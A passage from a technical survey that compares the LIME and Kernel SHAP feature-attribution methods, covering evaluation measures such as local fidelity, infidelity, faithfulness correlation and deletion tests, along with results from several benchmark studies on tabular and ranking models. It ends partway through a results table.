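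Conversely, LIME cannot have a lower error than Kernel SHAP under the Shapley kernel if the score includes the two endpoints with their infinite weight. Without the endpoints, Kernel SHAP can have the higher error even under its own finite weights, because it must still fit the endpoints exactly. In the three-trait review model, the finite-weight error is 0.56 for Kernel SHAP and 0.06 for the equal-weight fit. If each endpoint has a weight of 10,000, as in the SHAP project's notebook, the equal-weight fit's error exceeds 3,000.

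The table lists the main measures, the rows each one queries and the method whose training rows are closest to them.

| Measure | Range and better direction | Rows it queries | Closest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE over a neighbourhood | 0 upwards, lower is better | Rows sampled around the instance | LIME, if the test samples as LIME does |
| R² over a neighbourhood | Up to 1, higher is better | The same | The same |
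| F1 over a neighbourhood | 0 to 1, higher is better | The same | The same |
| Faithfulness correlation | −1 to 1, higher is better | The instance with a few features replaced | Kernel SHAP, if the replacement values match its background |
| Infidelity | 0 upwards, lower is better | The instance after a random change | Kernel SHAP for replaced features, gradient methods for tiny changes |
| Area under the deletion curve | Depends on the model's output, lower is better | The instance with its top one, two, three… features replaced | Kernel SHAP, on the same condition |
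| Distance from known importances | 0 upwards, lower is better | None | The method that reports in the same units |

### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this reasoning to eight explanation methods. In their framework, *local function approximation*, an explanation is the simple model

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

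where $x_0$ is the instance, $\xi$ is a random alteration of it, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of alterations, which defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ averages zero only if the surrogate and the black box agree throughout that neighbourhood. Each choice of $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$ gives a different method. LIME and Kernel SHAP both switch features on and off at random and both use squared error. In this framework they differ only in how often each coalition comes up, which depends on a distance kernel for LIME and on the Shapley kernel for Kernel SHAP. Gradient methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the instance, add small random amounts to the features instead.

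Han and colleagues then proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f, G)$ be the smallest worst-case error of any surrogate in $G$ over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least $d(f, G)$. The proof finds the input where the explanation is most wrong and uses the straight line from the instance to that input as the second neighbourhood. In the loan example, every linear surrogate differs from the black box by at least 0.0375 for at least one of the four combinations of debt and income. LIME's largest error is 0.08, for the applicant herself, and Kernel SHAP's is 0.075, for people with one of the two traits.

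The theorem shows that no method is best in every neighbourhood, but it doesn't rank LIME and Kernel SHAP in any particular one. The second neighbourhood may be of no practical interest. If the black box is linear, $d(f, G)$ is zero and one surrogate can fit every neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues tested the framework on World Health Organization (WHO) data for predicting life expectancy (2,938 rows, 20 features) and on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit (9,871 rows, 24 features). On each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, then explained their predictions for 100 test rows. LIME, Kernel SHAP and three related methods gave similar attributions, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient formed a separate group.

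They then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and recorded how much the prediction changed, where a smaller change is better. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and the related methods did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The pattern held for both datasets, and also when they altered the highest-ranked features, where a larger change is better.

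The way a test alters features mattered more in these experiments than the choice between LIME's kernel and the Shapley kernel. But the models probably contained only weak interactions between features, and without interactions the two kernels give the same attributions. On the WHO data, the networks' test error was only about 17% below that of linear regression, and on HELOC they were right 75% of the time, against 74% for logistic regression.

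### Fidelity over a neighbourhood

Local fidelity measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the black box's:

$$D_\mu(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\bigl[(g(z) - f(z))^2\bigr], \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{D_\mu}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{\operatorname{Var}_\mu f(z)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of test rows. For a classifier, some tests compare only the predicted classes, not the size of the outputs, and report F1, which is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$. $TP$ counts the rows that both models put in the positive class, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the rows that only one of them puts there. In the loan example, where no output exceeds 0.30, a cut-off of 0.5 leaves no row in the positive class, and F1 may be undefined.

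The test rows often come from a neighbourhood much like LIME's. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, computes RMSE on 50,000 synthetic rows within a set radius of the instance, with a distance kernel equivalent to LIME's. This is a reasonable way to define "near", but the resulting error is close to the one LIME minimises.

Even a surrogate fitted around the instance can fit poorly close to it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network on the half-moons data and chose 50 points on its decision boundary. Around each point he drew 3,000 rows from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, fitted a logistic surrogate and tested it on 4,500 new rows. The mean squared error was 0.0536 over all the test rows but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the point. Compared with always predicting the average, the surrogate removed 74% of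 the error overall but only 26% near the point. Only about 4% of rows from such a distribution fall within 0.3 of its centre, so the error there has little effect on the overall error. A single R² can therefore hide a poor fit near the instance, where accuracy matters most to the person receiving the explanation.

The test rows may also be impossible. When Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical columns of the UCI Adult data, about 73% of the resulting rows broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help. He also found that changing how LIME samples its rows changed the coefficients without a comparable change in the error on held-out rows, so two surrogates with equal fidelity can give different reasons for the same prediction.

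Fidelity to the model is also different from fidelity to the data. *Faithful to What?* reports surrogates that closely matched a neural network but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Some studies use the word "fidelity" for two different formulas. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, score LIME by its local R² but score SHAP by

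$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{MSE}\bigl(f(X),\ \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i(X)\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)}$$

This formula checks only whether the attributions add up to the prediction. Its stated justification is that Kernel SHAP's regression is approximate, but the endpoint constraint makes the total exact anyway, so Kernel SHAP always scores 1. LIME has to fit a whole neighbourhood without that constraint, so its total can differ from the prediction.

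### Correlation and infidelity

Other tests look at changes in the output. The *faithfulness correlation* replaces a random set $S$ of $n$ features with baseline values and compares the drop in output with the total attribution of those features:

$$\operatorname{Corr}_S\Bigl(f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

The row $x^{\setminus S}$ is the instance with the features in $S$ replaced. The best attributions for this measure come from an ordinary regression on coalitions only of size $M - n$, so neither LIME nor Kernel SHAP optimises it. But when $n$ is small, these coalitions contain nearly all the features, and Kernel SHAP gives them far more weight than default LIME does.

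Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the attributions, so small differences between them can change it greatly. In the review model with the added new-account trait, removing each of the four traits in turn lowers the score by 0.3, 1, 1 and 1. Kernel SHAP gives the traits attributions of 0.30, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33, which have a correlation of 1 with those drops. The equal-weight fit gives them 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which have a correlation of −1.

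*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a similar measure, the *faithfulness estimate*, in its benchmark. Versions differ in whether they keep the signs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) correlates the *size* of each attribution with the change in score after replacing features with their means. For a neural network, the average correlation was 0.28 with standard LIME and −0.07 with a protocol-aware version. A correct explanation can get a negative value. Suppose a linear model's three features contribute 3, −3 and 1, and the explanation reports exactly these numbers. Correlating their sizes (3, 3 and 1) with the signed changes gives −0.19.

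*Infidelity* replaces the correlation with a squared error, so scale matters. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\operatorname{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu_I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi - [\,f(x) - f(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $I$ is a random change to the instance. Whoever runs the test chooses the distribution $\mu_I$, and this choice determines the best explanation:

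$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\bigl[II^\top\bigr]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr]$$

If $I$ changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, $\phi^*$ is the gradient. If $I$ replaces sets of features with zeros, and the sets are weighted by the Shapley kernel, multiplying $\phi^*$ by the feature values gives the Shapley values. This requires an infinite weight on the row with every feature replaced, as in Kernel SHAP's regression. Without that row, and with only debt and income in the game, the best attributions in the loan example would be 0.20 each instead of 0.125.

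Infidelity also has a less obvious bias towards Kernel SHAP. It measures changes from the black box's actual output for the instance, so it discards LIME's intercept and treats every surrogate as exact at that point. Kernel SHAP fits its coefficients under that condition and LIME doesn't. In the loan example, if the test marks each missing feature with a 1 and uses LIME's default weighted sample, the infidelity is about 0.002 for Kernel SHAP and 0.007 for LIME. The ranking reverses if the test instead measures squared error on the same sample and LIME's surrogate keeps its intercept.

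Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a correlation favours Shapley values by construction. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the $k$ factors with the largest Shapley values. Let $\Delta(D)$ be the drop in the applicant's risk score when the factors in $D$ take the values of an approved applicant. If $D$ follows the finite part of the Shapley kernel, then

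$$\phi_i = c\,\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\Delta(D)\,\mathbf{1}\{i \in D\}\bigr] + C$$

with constants $c > 0$ and $C$ that are the same for every factor. It follows that the bank's list always has the highest correlation between $\Delta(D)$ and the share of the listed factors that $D$ contains. No list of the same length from LIME could score higher, although one could tie. A different distribution of $D$ could favour a different list.

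### Deletion tests

A deletion test, which some papers call a test of *selectivity*, uses only the ranking of the features. It starts from the instance, replaces the top-ranked feature with a baseline value, then the second, and so on, recording the output at each step. With $x^{(j)}$ for the row after $j$ replacements, the area under the curve is

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{j=0}^{M} f\bigl(x^{(j)}\bigr)$$

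A good ranking makes a high output fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, and a larger area is better.

Every row in such a test has some features from the instance and the rest from the baseline. Kernel SHAP computes its value function from exactly these rows if it uses the same baseline as the test. Default LIME draws its replacement values from bins of the training data, and few of its sampled rows resemble the first steps of the curve, where most features are still in place. A deletion test therefore partly checks whether the explainer removes features in the same way as the test. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices.

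Kernel SHAP's advantage doesn't guarantee it the best score. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, proved that sorting features by Shapley value gives the best possible area if the model is additive or, like logistic regression, an increasing function of an additive model. If the model has other kinds of interaction, a different order may do better. In an example based on theirs, three features add 3, 2 and 1 to an output of zero, but having the first two together subtracts 1.5. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting them in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which add up to 11. Inserting the third feature before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which add up to 11.5. This order does better because it delays the negative interaction. Sorting by Shapley value doesn't find it because each value averages a feature's effect over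 all orders.

Hama and colleagues also adapted the test to regression, where the output need not start high or end near zero. They measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its endpoints. For an additive model, a random ranking scores zero on average. Interactions shift that average, so a positive score does not by itself mean that a ranking is better than chance. Adding the insertion and deletion areas cancels the shifts.

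There are simpler versions that replace a fixed number of top features at once. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in output when the chosen features are removed, and higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only those features are kept, and lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four on-off features and compared three explanations of the same output, using the top two features of each:

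| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure scores a different explanation highest. The example has no sampling error, and the output never falls when a feature is switched on, so neither noise nor erratic behaviour can explain the disagreement.

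Deletion also produces unrealistic rows, so the output may drop because the row is strange rather than because the feature matters. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes the top features from the data, trains a new model and measures the loss of accuracy. This avoids testing a model on rows unlike its training data. But the new model can make up for a missing column by using a correlated one, so ROAR is weaker evidence of how the original model used its inputs.

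### Slopes and contributions

Some tests compare the attributions with importances the tester already knows, usually because the black box is a simple formula. These tests make no queries, and their results depend on the units of the known importances. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$, Han and colleagues show that SmoothGrad and the plain gradient return the slopes $w_j$. LIME and Kernel SHAP return the contributions $w_j x_j$ when they replace missing features with zero. Experiments with linear regression on the WHO data gave the same result. Han and colleagues treat the slopes as the right answer and recommend gradient methods for continuous data, but the contributions describe the same model just as accurately. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately. The LIME library's default coefficients for tabular data are not exactly slopes or contributions,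 because binning rescales them.

Units also cause trouble in tests of local fidelity. Kernel SHAP's surrogate accepts only ones and zeros, for present and missing, so it has no prediction for an applicant whose debt is 2,000 higher. To score it on such neighbours, a test has to convert the attributions into slopes. The LEAF framework, from *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, divides each attribution by the feature's distance from its background value $\mu_j$:

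$$w_j = \frac{\phi_j}{x_j - \mu_j}$$

This is the slope of the straight line from the background value to the instance. These two points may be far apart, and the model's slope near the instance may be quite different.

Suppose a bank's model outputs a default probability of 0.05 for debts up to 25,000 and adds 0.02 for every further 1,000. The applicant owes 30,000, so her probability is 0.15. The background is a single applicant who owes 10,000 and has a probability of 0.05. Dividing debt's Shapley value of 0.10 by the 20,000 difference in debt gives a slope of 0.005 per 1,000, a quarter of the true local slope of 0.02.

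| Debt | Black box | Kernel SHAP converted to a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 30,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 32,000 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The converted surrogate has an R² of 0.44 over these three rows, while a line fitted to them directly would have an R² of 1. The score is low because the surrogate uses a contribution over a distance of 20,000 to predict the effect of a change of 2,000. The Shapley kernel doesn't cause the difference. Debt is the only feature that matters, so there are no interactions, and LIME's weights would also give debt a contribution of 0.10 on the same coalitions. Converting that contribution would produce the same slope and the same R².

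The opposite conversion fails too. If LIME runs without binning on a narrow neighbourhood, it returns the local slope of 0.02. Multiplying this slope by the distance to the background predicts that replacing the applicant's debt would lower her probability by 0.40, but her probability is only 0.15.

Dividing a Shapley value by the feature's distance from the background average becomes unstable when that distance is small. Suppose the background has two applicants, one with no debt and one who owes 40,000. Their average debt is 20,000 and their average probability is 0.20. For an applicant who owes 20,100, the model outputs 0.05, so debt's Shapley value is −0.15 and the slope is −1.5 per 1,000. The converted surrogate predicts a probability of −1.45 for someone who owes 1,000 more, although the model still outputs 0.05. For an applicant who owes 19,900 and also gets 0.05, the slope is +1.5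 per 1,000. A single background row at the average avoids this problem, but any sampling error in the attribution still grows when the test divides it by a small distance.

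## Comparisons of LIME and Kernel SHAP on tabular data

Kernel SHAP outscored LIME in most of the comparisons described below, but LIME did better in a test of local fidelity. None of the experiments changed only the regression weights, so the scores also reflect other settings and are only indirect evidence about the Shapley kernel. Some experiments also used models without interactions, for which the weights hardly matter.

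### Correlation, deletion and stability

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues compared LIME and Kernel SHAP on 32 classification datasets with 4 to 1,776 features (93 on average). They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each dataset. They then explained the predictions for up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three got wrong. They used the Captum library's versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP rather than the methods' own packages, with 200 samples per explanation for each method.

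One of the measures Pereira and colleagues used was the faithfulness estimate, which correlates the attributions with the effects of replacing features (higher is better). They print it with the sign reversed, and the table below restores the sign. The rows group the models by F1 score, which here measures how well a model predicts the true classes.

| Model's F1 score (%) | LIME, correct predictions | Kernel SHAP, correct predictions | LIME, wrong predictions | Kernel SHAP, wrong predictions |
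|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55 | 0.08 | 0.57 | −0.10 | 0.53 |
| 55–60 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 60–65 | 0.03 | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.49 |
| 65–70 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 70–75 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 75–80 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 80–85 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 85–90 | −0.08 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.37 |
| 90–95 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 95–100 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

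Kernel SHAP has the higher average in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception is wrong predictions by the most accurate models, where LIME's average is higher. That band has a quarter as many results as the largest one.

Pereira and colleagues suggest that LIME's kernel width is a likely reason for its erratic scores. They set it to 0.1, whereas the LIME library's default for a table with 93 columns would be 7.2. At 0.1, a row at distance 1 from the instance has a weight below $10^{-21}$. Gaudel and colleagues got attributions of zero at the same width on wine data. How much the narrow kernel hurt LIME in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark depends on how widely the samples were spread. They did not test their explanation by trying other widths.

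A difference in units may also explain part of the gap. LIME drew its samples by adding normally distributed noise to the features. If it then fitted the surrogate to the noisy values themselves, its coefficients are slopes, but the faithfulness estimate compares them with contributions. Suppose a linear model has slopes of 2, 1 and 1 for three features that each average zero, and an instance has the values −1, 1 and 2. The features contribute −2, 1 and 2 to the output, and replacing each one with its average removes its contribution. Kernel SHAP returns these contributions and scores 1. LIME returns the slopes, which are also correct, and scores −0.97. The regression weights don't cause this difference, because the model has no interactions.

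The third method in the benchmark, Feature Ablation, replaces one feature at a time with its average and measures the change in output, which is nearly what the faithfulness estimate measures. Its average scores were between 0.79 and 0.99, and Pereira and colleagues attribute these high scores to the shared procedure. Kernel SHAP also replaces features with baseline values, so it probably gets some of the same advantage.

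Kernel SHAP lost its lead on selectivity, a deletion test that uses only the ranking of the features. LIME had the slightly better average in 14 of the 20 groups, Kernel SHAP in five, and they tied in one. The largest gap was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Feature Ablation scored about the same as both. Either all three methods ranked the features about equally well, or the test cannot distinguish good rankings from bad ones. The benchmark did not include a random ranking, which would have helped decide between these possibilities.

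LIME's explanations were much more stable than Kernel SHAP's. Pereira and colleagues made 20 slightly altered copies of each row and measured how much the explanation changed. In the 90–95 band, for correct predictions, the average change was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for Kernel SHAP. Across all the bands, Kernel SHAP's explanations changed 2.5 to 10 times as much as LIME's.

Much of Kernel SHAP's instability is probably sampling error. With 93 features, 200 samples give about two coalitions per feature. With 1,776 features, there are fewer sampled coalitions than unknown coefficients, so the regression has no unique solution. Patel's study of binning found Kernel SHAP more stable over repeated runs, but it evaluated 1,500 of only 4,096 possible coalitions. Sampling error would also lower the faithfulness estimate. Kernel SHAP's scores were lower for the more accurate models, whose explanations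 were generally spread over more features. A larger sample might therefore have widened Kernel SHAP's lead.

The benchmark's results tables pool the logistic regressions with the forests and boosted trees, so they do not show whether the gap between LIME and Kernel SHAP depends on how strongly features interact.

### Local fidelity

The clearest result in LIME's favor comes from *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021), in which Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi introduced the LEAF framework. Their example is a random forest that uses ten features, including personality traits, to predict whether a person is a frequent consumer of caffeine. The forest had 50 trees, each at most five levels deep, and gave the person in the example a score of 0.72. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 5,000 samples, and Amparore and colleagues kept the top four features from each explanation.

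They measured local fidelity as the F1 score between the surrogate's predictions and the forest's on rows sampled around the person. LIME scored 0.762 and Kernel SHAP 0.375. Amparore and colleagues warn that this measure may favour LIME, because LIME fits its surrogate to the same kind of neighbourhood.

The forest can contain interactions among up to five features, so the Shapley weights may have contributed to Kernel SHAP's low score. But LEAF also converts Kernel SHAP's attributions into slopes, which can produce a poor local fit even when only one feature matters. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes, and it covers only one prediction.

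Kernel SHAP did better on LEAF's other measures for the same person. *Local concordance* is one minus the difference between the surrogate's output and the black box's output for the instance. Kernel SHAP scored 0.949 and LIME averaged 0.78. Kernel SHAP would have scored 1 with all ten features, but its top four alone gave an output of 0.67 instead of the black box's 0.72. LIME's selection of features varied across the 50 repetitions, while Kernel SHAP selected the same four every time because 5,000 samples are more than enough to cover the 1,024 possible coalitions.

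Another measure, *prescriptivity*, tests whether an explanation helps to change the decision. LEAF finds the nearest point where the surrogate predicts an output of 0.5, then checks how close the black box's output is to 0.5 at that point. Kernel SHAP scored higher than LIME on this measure too, despite its low local fidelity.

Amparore and colleagues illustrate prescriptivity with a neural network that gave a 49-year-old smoker a heart risk of 0.81. Following Kernel SHAP's explanation, they changed three of her features, including lowering her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, and the risk fell to about 0.49. They chose this case because it worked well. The change is also large, and Kernel SHAP's converted slopes are better suited to large changes than to the smaller ones in the local-fidelity test.

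The caffeine result held only for some models. Amparore and colleagues repeated the comparison with six types of classifier and 100 people. LIME achieved high local fidelity for the linear, logistic and random-forest models, but both methods had very poor fidelity for a neural network and a support vector machine. These two models were also the most accurate, at 0.904 and 0.925, compared with 0.583 for the linear classifier. Presumably, much of what they had learned was non-linear, so no linear surrogate could reproduce it.

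Kernel SHAP's advantages also shrank on tables with more features. The other three datasets had 15, 30 and 279 features, too many for the library to evaluate every coalition by default. On these datasets, Kernel SHAP's explanations varied between runs and had limited local concordance. Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME and that its theoretical advantages are useful in practice only for tables with few features.

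### Distance from exact Shapley values

Some comparisons treat exact Shapley values as the correct answer. Doumard, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences*, did this on 304 classification datasets with at most 13 features each. They trained logistic regressions, support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees, and computed a reference explanation from all the coalitions. The error of a method was its average distance from that reference:

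$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\bigl|I_k(x_i) - I_k^{C}(x_i)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows, $p$ is the number of features, $I_k$ is the method's attribution for feature $k$, and $I_k^C$ is the reference value.

On tables with fewer than six features, Kernel SHAP came closest to the reference and LIME was farthest from it for every type of model. On tables with more features, a method that computes Shapley values within groups of correlated features was more precise than Kernel SHAP.

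This result is weak evidence of which method describes the model better, because the reference is a set of Shapley values. Even if LIME fitted its chosen neighbourhood perfectly, it would show an error whenever its coefficients differed from the Shapley values. In the loan example with a representative background, LIME's attribution for debt differs from the Shapley value by about 0.02, even though it comes from the best linear fit under LIME's weights.

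The settings also put LIME at a disadvantage, because Doumard and colleagues gave it 100 samples per explanation instead of the default 5,000. Kernel SHAP used the centres of ten clusters as its background data. Its default settings cover every coalition for tables with up to 11 features, so its error on these tables probably came mostly from how it treats missing features.

Doumard and colleagues also measured how concentrated the explanations were. For logistic regressions and support vector machines with ten features, LIME gave the top few features a smaller share of the total importance than the Shapley-based methods did. For the tree models, SHAP's explanations were more concentrated than those of every other method. Concentration could affect how simple an explanation looks, but a concentrated explanation is not necessarily faithful.

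### Known contributions

When a model is a sum of single-feature effects, a tester can calculate each feature's contribution directly. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2024) did this for 40 datasets in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* They trained linear regressions on 20 datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on the other 20. A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class, so its log-odds are a sum of one term per feature. They ran LIME and Kernel SHAP from each method's own library, with 5,000 samples each. Both methods explained the classifiers' log-odds, so none of the models had interactions on the scale being explained.

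The score was the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the known contributions:

| Model | LIME's average | Kernel SHAP's average | Datasets where LIME led | Datasets where Kernel SHAP led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 4 | 15 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 10 | 10 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 6 | 14 |

On one regression dataset, the methods tied. LIME's higher average for logistic regression depends on two datasets. On a loan dataset, LIME scored 0.49 and Kernel SHAP scored −0.22. On a spam dataset, LIME scored 0.86 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.22. Without these two, Kernel SHAP's average would be slightly higher than LIME's.

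The models have no interactions, so the Shapley kernel cannot have caused these gaps. Other settings, such as replacement values, binning or feature selection, must therefore account for differences in rank correlation as large as 0.8. An experiment on a model with interactions would have to rule out these settings as causes before attributing a gap to the kernel.

The known contributions may also be a poor standard for judging either method. They equal a coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, while Kernel SHAP measures the difference from the background. Suppose a logistic regression has a column that is 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for everyone else, with a coefficient of 0.5. For a salaried applicant, the column's known contribution is zero, but if 10% of the background is self-employed, Kernel SHAP gives it −0.05. A table with many categories has many such columns, and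 they can distort the ranking. This may help explain why both methods' scores for logistic regression fell as the number of categorical features rose.

Rahnama and colleagues also discuss two earlier benchmarks. On XAI-Bench, a 2021 collection of synthetic datasets, SHAP had higher faithfulness than LIME. In OpenXAI, a benchmark from 2022, gradient methods did better than both on many datasets. One of OpenXAI's tests compares explanations with the coefficients of a logistic regression. Rahnama and colleagues object that these coefficients are the same for every instance, while a local explanation should depend on the instance. The test also favours methods that report slopes, which puts Kernel SHAP at a disadvantage.

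In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) extended this kind of test to models with interactions. They generated 2,000 synthetic formulas, each a sum of terms that could involve one or more features. They also trained two kinds of model with this structure on real data: generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and sums of small neural networks. In an earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), they specify that "SHAP" means Kernel SHAP.

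The table gives their results for the three real tabular datasets. The error is the cosine distance between the explained contributions and the true ones, which is 0 if the two have the same proportions and 1 if they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Model | LIME's error | Kernel SHAP's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston housing | Neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
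| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | Neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | Neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |

These are the largest gaps in Kernel SHAP's favour in any of the comparisons, but they result mostly from how the test scores interactions. If two features interact, the test adds up their attributions and compares the total with the interaction's true contribution, without checking how the explanation divides that total between them.

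Exact Shapley values always pass such a test. Suppose the model is a sum of terms $C_j$, each with its own group of features $D_j$. The Shapley values in a group then satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in D_j}\phi_i = C_j(x) - \mathbb{E}[C_j]$$

where the expectation is over the background data. Carmichael and Scheirer add $\mathbb{E}[C_j]$ back to SHAP's total before scoring it, which leaves exactly $C_j(x)$. In the three-trait review model, for example, Kernel SHAP's attributions of 1/3 each add up to 1, the true contribution of the interaction. The test would give this explanation a perfect score, even though the surrogate's output is 0.67 for an applicant with two traits and the model's output is 0.

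LIME can fail the test even when it describes the model's local slopes correctly, because Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each LIME coefficient by the feature's value to get a contribution. For example, the model $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ has no interactions, and its true contributions at the point $(2, 1)$ are 4 and 3. The exact local slopes are also 4 and 3, but multiplying them by the feature values gives 8 and 3, which is a cosine distance of 0.04 from the true contributions.

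On the synthetic formulas, Kernel SHAP was again the most accurate method, but every method's error grew with more features, more interactions and more features per interaction. LIME also failed to produce explanations for many formulas. Among formulas with many features, it succeeded on the simpler ones, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as features were added.

Kernel SHAP's growing error cannot come from the way Shapley values divide interactions, because the test does not depend on that division and exact Shapley values would score perfectly. The more likely causes are sampling error and the library's feature selection. Musco and Witter found that Kernel SHAP's estimates get worse as the best linear fit gets worse, which is consistent with this explanation. For this measure, evaluating more coalitions should help more than changing the regression target.

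Carmichael and Scheirer also tested SHAPR, which implements the conditional value function that Aas and colleagues recommend for correlated features. On the Boston data, SHAPR's error was 0.111 for the GAM and 0.209 for the neural networks, while standard Kernel SHAP's was 0.001 for both. Carmichael and Scheirer measured error against the model's own formula, which favours the standard version, whereas Aas and colleagues measured it against conditional Shapley values.

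Another study with known feature contributions concerns learning to rank, which means ordering documents by their relevance to a search query. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues trained a ranking model on data from Yahoo, after reducing its 700 features to 100. The model adds up the outputs of 100 small neural networks, one per feature, so its features don't interact. They explained the model's output for the documents ranked second and tenth for 20 queries. Their main score measures how much an explanation's list of top features overlaps with the true list, averaged over lists of every length.

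With 5,000 samples, the results were as follows (higher is better):

| Method | Document ranked 2nd | Document ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with normally distributed noise around the document | 2.44 | 2.31 |
| LIME with evenly spread samples | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| LIME with evenly spread samples from the nearest cluster | 2.42 | 2.29 |
| LIME with samples between neighbouring documents | 2.12 | 2.13 |
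| LIME, official version | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Random attributions | 1.93 | 1.93 |

All four modified versions of LIME beat Kernel SHAP. Official LIME matched it, and both scored barely better than random attributions. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the list, most of the differences were small and the best-scoring method changed with the sample size.

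Feature selection is a plausible cause of Kernel SHAP's low overlap score. Rahnama and colleagues say both standard methods use it, and they left it out of their own versions. If an explanation keeps only ten of 100 features, the order of the other 90 is arbitrary, which alone would bring the overlap close to chance. The Shapley weights cannot explain the score, because the model has no interactions. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, since the score was the same with 500 samples as with 5,000.

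The modified versions also fitted a label instead of the model's score. The label was 1 if an altered document would rank above a chosen competitor. Rahnama and colleagues credit the improvement to avoiding LIME's binning, at least in comparison with two ranking methods that use bins. Since they changed the sampling, the labels and the feature selection together, the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

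### Several measures on boosted trees

In another learning-to-rank study, *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström explained a ranking model that has interactions and is made of boosted decision trees. They took documents from about 100 queries in each of three public datasets and gave LIME and Kernel SHAP the same number of samples (3,000 for MQ2008, 4,000 for Web10K and 5,000 for Yahoo).

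Each cell in the table gives LIME's score first and Kernel SHAP's second:

| | MQ2008 | Web10K | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 46 | 137 | 699 |
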